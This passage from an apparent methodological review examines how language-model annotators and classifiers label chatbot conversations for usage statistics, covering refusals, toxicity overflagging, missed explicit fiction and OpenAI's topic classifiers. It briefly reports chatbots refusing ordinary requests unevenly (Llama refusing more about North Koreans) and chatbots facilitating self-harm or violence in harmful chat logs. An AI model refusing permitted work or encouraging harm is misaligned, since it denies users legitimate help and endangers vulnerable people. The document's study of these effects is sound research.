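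The two models agreed on 89% of the replies that both had labelled. That figure is little help in judging the blocked conversations, which only WildGuard labelled. The models also disagreed sharply in one set of conversations with GPT-4o-mini, where WildGuard labelled as ordinary answers 82% of the replies that the main analysis counted as refusals. Kireyev attributes this to the chatbot's many partial refusals, in which it declines one thing and offers another.

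A company that sends refused chats to a second model has the same problem with its sensitive categories, because the share of sexual chats will depend partly on which chats that model labels as sexual. Kireyev repeated the analysis using only WildGuard's labels, and the larger effects mostly remained, but several small ones did not. Labelling every chat with both models costs more than retrying only the refusals, but it shows whether the choice of model affects the result.

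Reporting the refusals is the most honest option, and a company can combine it with retrying. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) give a good argument for reporting them in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, based on tests of whether chatbots treat groups unfairly. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with a history of mental illness, for example how the models would feel about renting a room to them. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of requests, about what practical action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

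Researchers often delete refusals before they score the answers, which hides any difference in how often a model refuses questions about different groups. Kashif and colleagues included the refusals and scored all the responses with seven tools. The tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated polite refusals as unbiased, so including refusals made the group that Llama refused more often look less badly treated. With one language model as the judge, answers about North Koreans were 2.38 times as likely to be rated biased as answers about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 2.03 times as likely when they were included.

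Kashif and colleagues argue that a more accurate judge would still miss the difference in refusals, because each tool reads one response at a time and the difference appears only when someone compares the two groups. They call this a limit of coverage and recommend publishing each group's refusal rate next to the scores for the answers.

In their study, the refusals came from the chatbots rather than the annotators, but the argument also applies to usage labels. Labelling the 9,705 chats more accurately would not reveal the categories of the 295 that have no label. Their recommendation is harder to follow here. They knew the nationality in each prompt, but the company doesn't know the category of a refused chat because the annotator was supposed to determine it. The company could instead report refusal rates by something it knows, such as the language, the date or the score from an automatic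 moderation tool. If most of the refused chats had high scores for sexual content, the true share would probably be near the top of the range.

If the privacy rules allow it, people can also read some of the refused chats. Suppose they read a random 50 of the 295 and find that 34 are sexual. That suggests about 200 of the refused chats are sexual, which would put the overall share at about 5.0%, give or take 0.4 points. Reading 50 chats would reduce the range from almost three percentage points to less than one.

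These findings depend on counting refusals correctly. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't", and their first search missed 20 refusals because Llama had used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 were about North Koreans, and without them the ratio in the second set of requests would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. Studies can also count too many refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used a small language model to help detect refusals by 26 models, and a later check found that 36.5% of the 218,901 responses it had counted as refusals were probably not refusals.

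## Sexual, violent and illicit chats: labels that miss and labels that exaggerate

Even when a model labels a sensitive chat instead of refusing, it can err in either direction. It may label explicit role-play as ordinary fiction, or a student's security homework as hacking. In two studies from 2026 that compared models' labels with human ones, most of the errors were false alarms. These results don't support a general rule that language models sanitize what they read, which would make errors toward the innocent label much more common.

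### Missed fiction and flagged résumés

Anthropic runs automatic classifiers that flag chats for breaking its usage policy. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check them on 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from the autumn of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). Across Clio's groups of conversations, the average score and the fraction that the classifiers had flagged had a correlation of 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

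Groups with high scores and few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing something. These groups were mostly sexual or violent fiction. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

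Groups of chats with low scores but many flags looked like false alarms. The classifiers flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés are full of personal details and the usage policy bans tracking people. They also flagged programming questions that touched on security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which list weapons and the damage they do.

The classifiers plausibly flagged violent vocabulary and missed explicit material in stories or translations. But Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's score as correct, so a group in which Claude's scores were too high would look the same as one in which the classifiers missed real violations. The unflagged 40% of the extreme-fiction group isn't a miss rate either, because some of those conversations may have been milder than the group's title suggests.

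The scores measure how concerning a chat is, which is slightly different from whether it violates a policy. The prompt gives an example for each level, such as a heated but civil political debate for 2 and possible self-harm for 4. None of the examples mentions sex or fiction, so Claude had no example to follow when scoring an explicit novel. A chat in which someone tells Claude they want to die should score 4 even though the person has broken no rule, so a classifier that doesn't flag it and a model that scores it 4 could both be right.

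### What the human check secures

The main support for the scores is their rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of 200 conversations. This is decent evidence that Claude can tell alarming chats from harmless ones, but it doesn't show whether Claude's scores are too high or too low overall (see the earlier discussion of Clio).

It is also weak evidence that Claude can tell a mild case from a severe one, because the safety tools had already flagged half of the 200 conversations. Suppose the reviewers rated all 100 random conversations 1 and spread their ratings of the 100 flagged ones evenly from 2 to 5. A model that rated every random conversation 1 and every flagged one 4 would have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the reviewers, although it couldn't tell a mild flagged conversation from a severe one.

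The sample probably contained few harmful chats that the tools had missed, yet the comparison with the classifiers depends most on reliable scores for those chats. It is also unclear which model's scores the reviewers checked, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the scorer in the main text, but in the appendix Claude 3 Haiku answers this kind of question about each conversation.

A better check would have been to have people read a random sample from the groups where the scores and the classifiers disagreed most. Without that check, the comparison is useful for finding suspicious groups, as Anthropic used it, but not for measuring how much explicit fiction the classifiers miss.

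### Harmful chats that a moderation tool missed

Older evidence of misses comes from people reading conversations rather than from a model's score. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (*LMSYS-Chat-1M*, 2023) released a million conversations with 25 chatbots and ran OpenAI's moderation tool on every message. The tool flagged something in 5% of the conversations, most often sexual content. When they read some of the conversations themselves, they found many potentially harmful ones that the tool had not flagged, so they expected the true share to be higher than 5%.

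They did not estimate how much higher. They picked 110 messages that the tool had let through, labelled them by hand (25 turned out to be harmless), and had several models sort them into five types of harm. GPT-4 scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. A newer version of the moderation tool scored 0.36. The test was hard on the tool because the researchers built it from messages the earlier version had let through, so the miss rate on these messages is a poor guide to the miss rate on all traffic.

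Claude 2's accuracy was only 0.32 and a small Llama 2 model's was 0.00, but Llama refused nearly every request and Claude refused some. These scores therefore don't show that the models mistook harmful messages for innocent ones, since low accuracy can come from refusals as well as from sanitizing.

These models are now obsolete, but their tags are still in the data. Anyone who uses the tags to count toxic chats, or to remove them before a study, will also miss the toxic chats that the models failed to tag.

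A model that writes its own titles can describe the same material bluntly. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, it titled one large group "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". This is some evidence that models don't generally soften their labels, but it doesn't show how Clio labeled any explicit chats it put in other groups.

### News comments that models call toxic

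There is good evidence that current models' labels exaggerate. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same question and definitions that people had originally used to rate comments on news sites. Most comments had four human raters, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. The human ratings classed 7.6% of the comments as toxic, while Haiku flagged 22% and Sonnet 27%.

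Haiku also missed many toxic comments while overstating how common they were. In a sample of about 60,000 comments, human raters labeled 7.5% as toxic. Haiku flagged 65% of those and 18.8% of the rest. Because most comments were not toxic, the false flags added 17.4 percentage points (0.188 × 92.5%) to Haiku's reported share, while the correct ones added 4.9 (0.65 × 7.5%). Haiku therefore reported 22.3% of the sample as toxic, about three times the human raters' figure.

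Haiku flagged some non-toxic comments as toxic partly because they contained the word "you". Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater, judged against the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

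Five open models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, had the same weakness. Yue and Vance adjusted each model to flag about as many comments as the raters had, so that a stricter model wouldn't look more biased just because it flagged more. The adjusted models still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.0 times as often as non-toxic comments with none.

Yue and Vance found that even among comments no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or offensive in any other way, Haiku's flag rate rose from 8.3% for those without "you" to 42.9% for those with four or more. The models were therefore probably not just reacting to subtle rudeness that the raters had overlooked. When Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns, rewriting every "you" in the sample in the third person, Haiku's false flags fell from 18.8% to 15.8% of the non-toxic comments. The word itself had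 an effect, but most of the false flags had some other cause.

The error was large enough to reverse a finding about online arguments. Human ratings showed toxicity falling by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies in a thread, while Haiku's labels showed it rising by 0.93 points, mainly because people deeper in a thread address each other more often.

This error may matter little for usage figures. Yue and Vance also tested Haiku on conversations between crowd workers and chatbots, where most harmless turns address the other party anyway. Haiku was no more likely to flag a harmless turn there if it contained "you". Other words could still cause errors in chatbot logs, as weapon names may have done with the Dungeons & Dragons statistics. A company would have to check its own data for them.

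### Romantic, suicidal and violent messages in real chats

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to usage labelling. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash each message along with the three before it, and the model rated from 0 to 10 how well the message fitted each of 28 descriptions, called codes. They usually counted a code as present if it scored at least 7, but required at least 9 for codes about suicide and violence, to reduce false alarms.

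They then checked 20 messages for each code, of which Gemini had marked ten as matches and the other ten were random. Three people labelled each message, and their majority served as the reference answer. These are the results for the codes about relationships, loneliness and harm:

| What the message contains | Kappa, Gemini and human majority | Kappa among the humans | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
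| User expresses romantic interest | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| User expresses friendship | 0.36 | 0.51 | 7 | 0 |
| Chatbot expresses friendship | 0.03 | 0.11 | 5 | 2 |
| User feels isolated | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |
| User has suicidal thoughts | 0.80 | 0.86 | 2 | 0 |
| Chatbot acknowledges the feelings behind them | 0.50 | 0.57 | 5 | 0 |
| Chatbot discourages self-harm | 0.70 | 0.93 | 3 | 0 |
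| Chatbot facilitates self-harm | 0.30 | 0.48 | 7 | 0 |
| User has violent thoughts | 0.80 | 0.79 | 2 | 0 |
| Chatbot acknowledges the feelings behind them | 0.30 | 0.41 | 7 | 0 |
| Chatbot discourages violence | 0.30 | 0.33 | 7 | 0 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 0.30 | 0.88 | 7 | 0 |

With only 20 messages per code, one changed label can move kappa by about 0.1, so small differences in the table mean little. Gemini recognized users' feelings well but was much worse at judging how the chatbot had responded. Some of the low figures reflect vague codes, since human raters could hardly agree on what counts as friendship from a chatbot. Vagueness doesn't explain Gemini's errors on messages in which a chatbot facilitates violence. The raters agreed closely on that code, but Gemini applied it to seven messages that most raters said didn't fit.

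The column of zeros is weak evidence that the labels miss few suicidal or violent messages, because such messages are so rare in these logs that ten random messages will almost never include one. The high cutoff makes misses more likely, and Moore and colleagues warn that people use many euphemisms for suicide.

Across all 28 codes, Gemini produced 116 false alarms and eight misses. These totals overstate the imbalance, because half of the messages were ones that Gemini had already marked. In the random half, which had 280 messages, the human majority found the code in 25 and Gemini found it in 49, about twice as many, even though Gemini missed six of the 25.

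Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had marked with the two most sensitive codes, suicidal thoughts and violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent. Without this review, the study would have overcounted suicidal messages by 17% and violent ones by 62%, assuming Gemini missed no real cases. Nobody searched the unmarked messages to check that assumption.

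Moore and colleagues did not review the chatbot's responses in the same way. Their finding that chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases apparently relies on the code for facilitating violence. A majority of the human reviewers confirmed that code for only three of the ten messages that Gemini had marked with it. The labels may be more accurate right after a user has expressed a violent thought, but they didn't test this.

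Fiction and metaphor caused some of the false alarms. Gemini marked a mystical passage about resurrecting people as facilitating self-harm, and one about blowing up imaginary worlds as facilitating violence. One of the three human raters chose the same label each time. The researchers had already revised their instructions repeatedly to help the model tell role-play from sincere statements. Anthropic's comparison had found the opposite problem, where a fictional setting seemed to hide harmful material.

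### The same posts under a different question

Yue and Vance's study also shows how much the direction of error depends on the question. Haiku labelled posts that earlier researchers had collected from Reddit and the social network Gab by searching for hateful keywords.

| Share of posts | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku: toxic | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| Haiku: hate speech | 14.8% | 41.0% |
| Human raters: hate speech | 23.6% | 43.3% |

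Haiku tripled the share of toxic news comments, but the figures for toxicity are not necessarily wrong, because an insult can be toxic without being hate speech. When Haiku answered the same question as the human raters, it reported too little hate speech on both sites, and on Reddit it under-counted by more than a third. It labeled 14.8% of Reddit posts as hateful, but about 4.4 of those percentage points came from wrongly flagging 5.8% of the posts that were not hateful. The remaining 10.4 points mean that it found only about 44% of the hateful posts. It may have missed many of them because it saw one post at a time, while the human raters had read whole conversations.

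A question can also lead a model to mention sensitive content that may not be there. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about 200 books that Americans had tried to remove from schools or libraries, and about 200 with no record of such a challenge. The models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of their answers about the challenged books, although the researchers estimate that only 60% to 70% of those books contain any. They also mentioned it in 44.5% of their answers about the other books, of which an estimated 5% or so contain any.

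The models that Yu and colleagues tested mentioned sex too often for both challenged and unchallenged books, and the excess was larger for the unchallenged ones. The gap between the two groups was 43 percentage points in the models' answers, compared with about 60 in the books themselves. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate a real link between challenged books and sex, but that should have made the gap wider than the real one. A general tendency to mention sex too often is a simpler explanation and fits the figures better.

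The study is only indirect evidence about annotators, because the models answered questions about titles and did not label any text. Some questions practically invited a mention of sex, such as one about a book's most controversial or explicit scenes. The researchers counted mentions by searching for keywords, which can count an answer that says a book has no sexual content. Violence came up more often for the unchallenged books (86% of answers, compared with 76% for the challenged ones), but we can't tell whether that was too often without an estimate of how many of the books are violent.

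### Topic or violation

Much of the disagreement about sanitizing comes from using the word "label" for different judgments. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to translate an explicit chapter of a novel. If the taxonomy sorts chats by task, the correct label is "translation". If it sorts them by topic, the correct label is "sex", and if it sorts them by whether they break Anthropic's rules, this chat counts as a violation. A conversation with someone who feels suicidal belongs under self-harm as a topic, but counting it as misuse would be a mistake.

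Models probably don't sanitize conversations as a general rule. When researchers asked current models whether a text was toxic or contained a particular kind of harm, the models usually overreported it, though Haiku's labels for hate speech are an important exception. The evidence that sexual and violent material gets missed comes from dedicated safety classifiers, which may not make the same mistakes as a general model with a prompt, and it mostly concerns fiction, role-play and translation.

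The effect of language on how accurately harmful chats are labeled is mostly unknown. Clio's accuracy on invented conversations about ordinary topics varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, but Tamkin and colleagues don't report accuracy by language for harmful conversations. The classifiers' trouble with translations of explicit content might come from the languages involved, or from translation normally being a harmless task.

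It is still reasonable to suspect that models soften topic labels, and the best direct evidence is Clio's overly generic group titles. None of these studies had people label a random sample of fiction and role-play chats by topic and compared their labels with a model's. Without that comparison, readers can't judge whether a published share of sexual conversations is too low.

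## OpenAI's ChatGPT usage study: which topics the classifier over-counts and under-counts

Chatterji and colleagues compared a model's topic labels with human ones on ordinary chats and reported which topics the model chose too often or too rarely. Overall, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But it put too few messages in Self-Expression, the group of topics that includes relationships and role play, so the small published shares for those topics may be too low. The test used only 149 messages, which is too few to estimate the size of the undercount.

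### Labels for messages that nobody reads

Five classifiers, each a prompt given to a language model, label each sampled message, and the researchers see only the labels. The labels record whether the message is for work, what its topic is, whether the user is asking, doing or expressing, which of 332 work activities it involves, and whether the user seems happy with the reply. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means requesting output such as an email or code, and "expressing" means neither. GPT-5 assigns the satisfaction label, and the smaller GPT-5-mini assigns the rest.

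The classifiers need the earlier messages in a conversation because many messages are unclear on their own. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who types "10 more", which makes sense only after the user's earlier request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers.

For the test on WildChat, the study used 46 messages to choose the prompts and models, and a separate 149 to measure how well the final versions worked. The separation matters because a prompt tuned on the test messages would look better than it is. Three in-house annotators labelled each of the 149 messages, and the majority label served as the reference answer. A senior annotator broke ties.

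| What the classifier judges | Kappa, model and human plurality | Average kappa between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work or not | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Interaction quality (was the user satisfied?) | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The comparison favours the model, which seems to beat the people on everything except interaction quality. The plurality label smooths out each person's quirks, so almost anyone would agree with it better than with a single colleague. Chatterji and colleagues also report a kappa for groups of annotators, which allows a fairer comparison. For topics, it was 0.46 among the three people and 0.48 with the model added. Three people form three pairs and the model adds three more, so the model's pairs must average about 0.50 to raise the overall figure to 0.48. The same estimate gives about 0.70 for work and 0.66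 for asking, doing or expressing. The model was therefore about as good as another person, and perhaps slightly better.

The model's agreement with human annotators on topics was fairly low, with a kappa of 0.56. If the 149 test messages had roughly the same mix of topics as ChatGPT messages overall, the model's topic matched the annotators' most common choice about 65% of the time and differed on about 50 messages.

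The topic test also used the seven broad groups, not the 24 categories that the model chooses from. If the model filed a role-play message under greetings and chitchat, the answer still counted as correct because both categories belong to Self-Expression. The test did not separately check the categories behind the most quoted small figures, 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% for games and role play.

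### Which topics gain and lose

Compared with the human annotators, the model under-labelled Seeking Information, Technical Help and Self-Expression. It over-labelled Practical Guidance, Multimedia and Other.

Most of the confusion was between Seeking Information and Practical Guidance. Chatterji and colleagues define guidance as advice tailored to the user, such as a personal training plan, and information as facts that are the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. But the classifier prompt does not mention this distinction. It lists "What is regenerative agriculture?" as specific information and "How do black holes work?" as tutoring, which counts as Practical Guidance. A careful person could easily label either question the other way.

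The unclear boundary between Practical Guidance and Seeking Information explains why people and the model disagree, but not why the model chooses Practical Guidance more often than people do. This bias matters because the published shares are close, at about 29% for Practical Guidance and 24% for Seeking Information in mid-2025. Correcting the bias would narrow the gap and might reverse the order. The combined share of about 53% is more reliable because confusing the two topics does not change their total.

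The classifier may over-count Multimedia partly because of the test data. WildChat contains many requests to write prompts for image generators, which a person might label as writing and the model might label as image creation. This error may be rarer in ChatGPT conversations, because ChatGPT can make images itself and its users have less reason to ask for such prompts.

The other classifiers had milder biases. Chatterji and colleagues found little systematic error in the work labels. The model chose "doing" somewhat more often than people did, mostly for messages that people labelled "asking". Asking was still the most common use, at 49% of messages compared with 40% for doing, so this error can't explain asking's lead. OpenAI still publishes shares for the three kinds of use, with data up to September 2026, so these biases could affect current figures.

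### A preference for harmless categories?

The model's errors only partly fit the idea that it avoids sensitive labels. As that idea predicts, it assigned too few messages to Self-Expression, which includes people's feelings, their relationships and requests for an AI girlfriend. But it also assigned too few to Technical Help and Seeking Information, which cover subjects that aren't sensitive, such as programming questions and facts about Marie Curie. It assigned too many to Practical Guidance, even though that category includes health, which is among the more sensitive subjects people raise.

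The excess in Other is harder to interpret. The group could include refusals, but it also includes questions about the chatbot itself and perhaps very short messages that a person could categorize and the model could not.

The model may tend to treat messages as requests for help. This would explain the extra "doing" labels and why some personal messages might end up under guidance. The prompt's examples show how close these categories are, since "Give me tips for reducing stress" counts as health and self-care, and "Im feeling worried" counts as personal reflection. A message that includes both could get either label. A preference for common labels doesn't explain the pattern. It would account for the gain in Practical Guidance, the most common topic on ChatGPT, but Seeking Information is also common and lost messages, while Multimedia and Other are small and gained them.

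The test is therefore weak evidence that the model generally tends to choose innocuous categories. It could hardly have detected such a tendency, because a model can soften a label only if the taxonomy contains a blunter one that it should have chosen, and none of the 24 categories names sex, violence or crime.

### Too few messages to test the small categories

A topic with a 4% share accounts for about six of the 149 test messages. If the model found three of the six, its true sensitivity for that topic could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. A topic with a 0.4% share, the published figure for role play in ChatGPT, would account for less than one test message on average, and there would be a 55% chance that the test contained none.

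Role play may make up more than 0.4% of WildChat. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, to label three public collections of chats. It found role play or social simulation in 3.0% of conversations in WildChat, 7.6% in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared, and 9.3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. This doesn't show that 0.4% is wrong, because the study used a different taxonomy and allowed several labels for each conversation. Even at 3%, only four or five of the test messages would have been role play.

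The published 1.9% for relationships could result from quite different true shares. If the model finds 60% of relationship messages and wrongly counts 0.1% of other messages, the true share is about 3%. If it finds 90% and wrongly counts 0.5%, the true share is about 1.6%. The model under-labels Self-Expression, which makes the higher figure more plausible, although the messages it missed might have been mostly greetings and jokes.

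Even allowing for these errors, companionship is unlikely to be the main use of ChatGPT, although the earlier ranking by hand suggested it was. For relationship messages to be as common as tutoring, at 10.2%, the classifier would have to miss more than four in five of them, and the test gave no sign of a miss rate that high. It is reasonable to read the 1.9% figure as "a few percent", but not as evidence that the share is below 3%.

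### The people saw a model's summary

The human annotators and the model worked from different material. Because conversations can be long, the annotators saw the user's final message and a one-sentence summary of the earlier messages, written by a language model. They did not see the chatbot's reply.

The précis could influence the human labels, because the model that writes it is prompted to give the user's intent in the last message in at most 25 words, which is very close to what the annotators had to decide. Two of the sample summaries are "User is complaining about grandmother" and "User is asking for help fixing python databricks error", and the second leaves an annotator little to decide.

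Suppose a woman spends several messages describing her divorce, then writes "make it sound less angry" about a letter to her former husband. The summary might be "User is rewriting a letter to be less angry". The people and the classifier would then probably both choose a writing category, and the test would count the label as correct. Someone who read the whole conversation might have chosen personal reflection instead. The summary can therefore raise the agreement between people and the model and hide mistakes that the two models share.

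The size of this effect is unclear, and for many messages the summary would have been accurate and useful. Chatterji and colleagues could have measured the effect by showing some annotators the full conversation, at least for the 149 test messages. Those messages came from WildChat, which is public, so privacy would not have prevented this.

### WildChat users are not ChatGPT users

Other researchers have applied the same prompts to WildChat, which provides good evidence of how much the two groups differ. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) labelled 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia and compared them with OpenAI's global Signals data.

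| Share of use | Australian WildChat | ChatGPT worldwide (Signals) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asking | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Expressing | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Practical Guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-Expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Ma and colleagues also sampled WildChat conversations from Canada, China, Britain and the United States. The share related to work was higher than the Signals figure in all four, from 40.9% in Britain to 83.8% in China, so differences specific to Australia rather than WildChat could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. The tendency to choose "doing" too often is also far too small to explain a difference of 35 percentage points.

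Error rates measured on WildChat may therefore not apply to ChatGPT. A classifier may do well on direct requests such as "translate this" and worse on a rambling message that mixes a question with a complaint. If WildChat has more direct requests, the test overstates the classifier's accuracy on ChatGPT. The classifier could also over-count a topic in one dataset and under-count it in the other, and requests for image prompts may be an example.

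### An erotic story counts as fiction

The taxonomy has no category for sexual material, so an erotic story counts as fiction, sexual role play as games and role play, and a question about contraception as health. Even perfectly accurate labels would not show how much sexual material people write with ChatGPT.

Fiction is the smallest of the study's five writing categories, so erotic stories can't be a large part of ChatGPT use unless the classifier puts many of them in other categories. This rough limit doesn't cover sexual material in translation, editing or role play, and the study excluded banned accounts. Measuring the share of sexual conversations would require a separate classifier that checks every message for sexual content, whatever the task.

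OpenAI's taxonomy also has no category for religion or earning money online, so it spreads such conversations among general categories like how-to advice and specific information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a study also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They labelled the conversations with OpenAI's taxonomy and also grouped them by similarity, without a fixed list of categories. The groups included religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and advice on earning money online in India and Pakistan. In Brazil, self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% of the total.

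Adding missing categories in a second step preserves the mistakes of the first. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a study that gave each conversation one main purpose from a taxonomy closely based on OpenAI's. A model then searched three of the categories for narrower topics: health for physical and mental health, how-to advice for legal and financial questions, and relationships for parental and family advice. If the first step put a conversation about depression under relationships, the second could label it only as family advice or "none", and the mental health count would miss it. Checking every conversation for mental health would avoid this problem, but it would take more computation and could produce more false positives.

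### Were users satisfied?

The interaction quality classifier labels interactions "good", "bad" or "unknown" based on signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. Chatterji and colleagues do not publish its prompt. They report that good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by July 2025, up from about three times in late 2024.

The labels behind these figures are very noisy. The model's kappa with the human plurality was 0.14, with a plausible range of 0.01 (practically chance) to 0.27. People agreed with one another only slightly better, so the main problem is probably that it is hard to tell from a short follow-up message whether someone is happy.

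In the test, GPT-5 chose "bad" somewhat less often than people did, which would make users look more satisfied than they are. But it chose "bad" more often than people did on the 46 development messages, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. GPT-5 might also be lenient toward OpenAI's own chatbot, but this test can't show that because the WildChat conversations all came from OpenAI models.

Chatterji and colleagues also compared the labels with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used about 60,000 replies that a user had rated and then followed with another message, and 86% of these had a thumbs-up. After a thumbs-up, the label "good" was 9.5 times as common as "bad". After a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally common.

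This is much better evidence than the 149 messages that the classifier detects something real, but it is also evidence that individual "bad" labels are unreliable. If 1,000 rated replies received a "good" or "bad" label and 86% of them had a thumbs-up, the classifier would label as "bad" about 82 of the 860 replies that users liked and about 70 of the 140 that they disliked. It would report about 152 bad interactions, close to the 140 thumbs-down, but more than half of its "bad" labels would be on replies that users had liked.

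Some of those mismatches may not be mistakes, because a user can like a reply and still complain about one detail. People who press the buttons may also differ from other users. Still, the classifier is better for tracking broad trends than for counting unhappy users.

Comparisons between topics need particular care because users may report some kinds of failure less often than others. Self-Expression had the highest ratio of good to bad interactions, at more than seven to one, compared with 2.7 to one for Technical Help. Someone whose code still crashes will usually say so in the next message, but someone who feels that the chatbot misunderstood their grief may just stop writing, leaving no complaint for the classifier to detect.

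### The same prompts in later studies

OpenAI published most of its prompts, so other researchers can use them to produce comparable figures. Reusing the prompts can also repeat OpenAI's classification errors, especially if researchers treat the original test as proof that the prompts work in every setting.

Ma and colleagues did not retest the classifiers they reused, because Chatterji and colleagues had already validated them. This is somewhat reasonable, since both studies used WildChat. But 39% of the Australian conversations were not in English, and a test with 149 messages provides little evidence about how well the classifiers handle Persian or Yoruba. Ma and colleagues did check their new classifier, which sorted conversations about Australia into subjects such as housing and education. It had a kappa of 0.715 with human labels on 100 conversations. A similar check of the reused prompts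 would have been worthwhile.

In Ma and colleagues' study, Self-Expression was generally below 10% of the Australian conversations through most of 2023 and 2024, then rose to 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. They suggest that people were using the chatbot for more personal and reflective conversations, but Self-Expression also includes greetings, and the later WildChat data has unexplained spikes in traffic. Conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05 turns, so hardly any went beyond one exchange. A few heavy users or automated scripts that send "hello" could produce the same rise. Reading 100 of the June conversations would probably show which explanation is right.

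Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tested GPT-5-mini's asking, doing and expressing labels. One of them labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers, and the kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.55. The model found 78% of the conversations that the annotator labelled "expressing", but the annotator agreed with only 35% of the model's "expressing" labels. The model therefore used that label about 2.2 times as often as the annotator did (0.78 / 0.35).

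In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, the model over-counted emotional conversations, whereas the classifier in the ChatGPT test put too few messages in Self-Expression. The labels "expressing" and Self-Expression measure different things, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also changed the definition of "expressing". OpenAI defines it as neither asking for information nor requesting a task. Their definition is sharing emotions, statements or reflections, so a user who describes their symptoms and then asks about a medicine fits both "expressing" and "asking". This small change in wording may have led the model to label many requests as expressions of feeling.

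The error affects one of the study's main findings, that expressive use grew from a few percent of conversations to about a fifth. If only 35% of the expressive labels were right at the end of the period, about 13 of those 20 percentage points were false positives. Since the category started at only a few percent, most of its reported growth would come from false positives.

People's behavior may still have changed. When one of the researchers read 100 "expressing" conversations from each country, nearly all contained a request as well as a personal disclosure. People may have learned to give the chatbot more personal context when they ask for help, which is different from talking to it mainly to express themselves. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recognize the problem and call the raw shares upper bounds.

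They checked the topic labels only by comparing the resulting shares with OpenAI's published shares. This is a much weaker check than comparing the labels with human ones, because both sets of figures come from GPT-5-mini with the same category definitions. If the model labels too many questions as Practical Guidance in both datasets, the shares will match and both will be wrong.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations for *SHARECHAT* that people had shared through public links from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They labelled each user message using OpenAI's 24 categories and almost the same prompt wording, but with a different model, the small Llama 3.1 8B.

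Two of the researchers labelled 100 English messages to test Llama. The kappa between the two researchers was 0.70, and after they settled their disagreements, Llama matched their labels on 82% of the messages. This doesn't show that Llama is a better annotator than GPT-5-mini, because the shared conversations may be clearer than those in WildChat and the two researchers probably knew the taxonomy well. The test also had only about four messages for each of the 24 categories, and it left out other languages, which make up more than a third of the conversations in the collection.

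According to the prompt, the label "other" should be pretty rare, yet 19.0% of requests, and 25.5% of those to Claude, ended up in the Other/Unknown group. This is a possible problem that the accuracy figure doesn't show. Yan and colleagues suggest that Claude's users write complex requests that fit no single category. Llama may also have chosen "other" or "unclear" when it failed to identify the topic or avoided naming it. Until someone reads a sample of these messages, the shares of the named topics could all be too low, and the comparison between Claude and the other chatbots is especially doubtful.

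## Completed or not, mixed or clear: the pull toward the most common label

When it is unclear which label fits, a model may default to the most common one, which would inflate large categories and shrink small ones. In two studies from 2026, a model gave most conversations the same label. This pull could explain that pattern, but so could other causes, and the human labels in these studies don't clearly show such a pull.

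### Did the chatbot complete the task?

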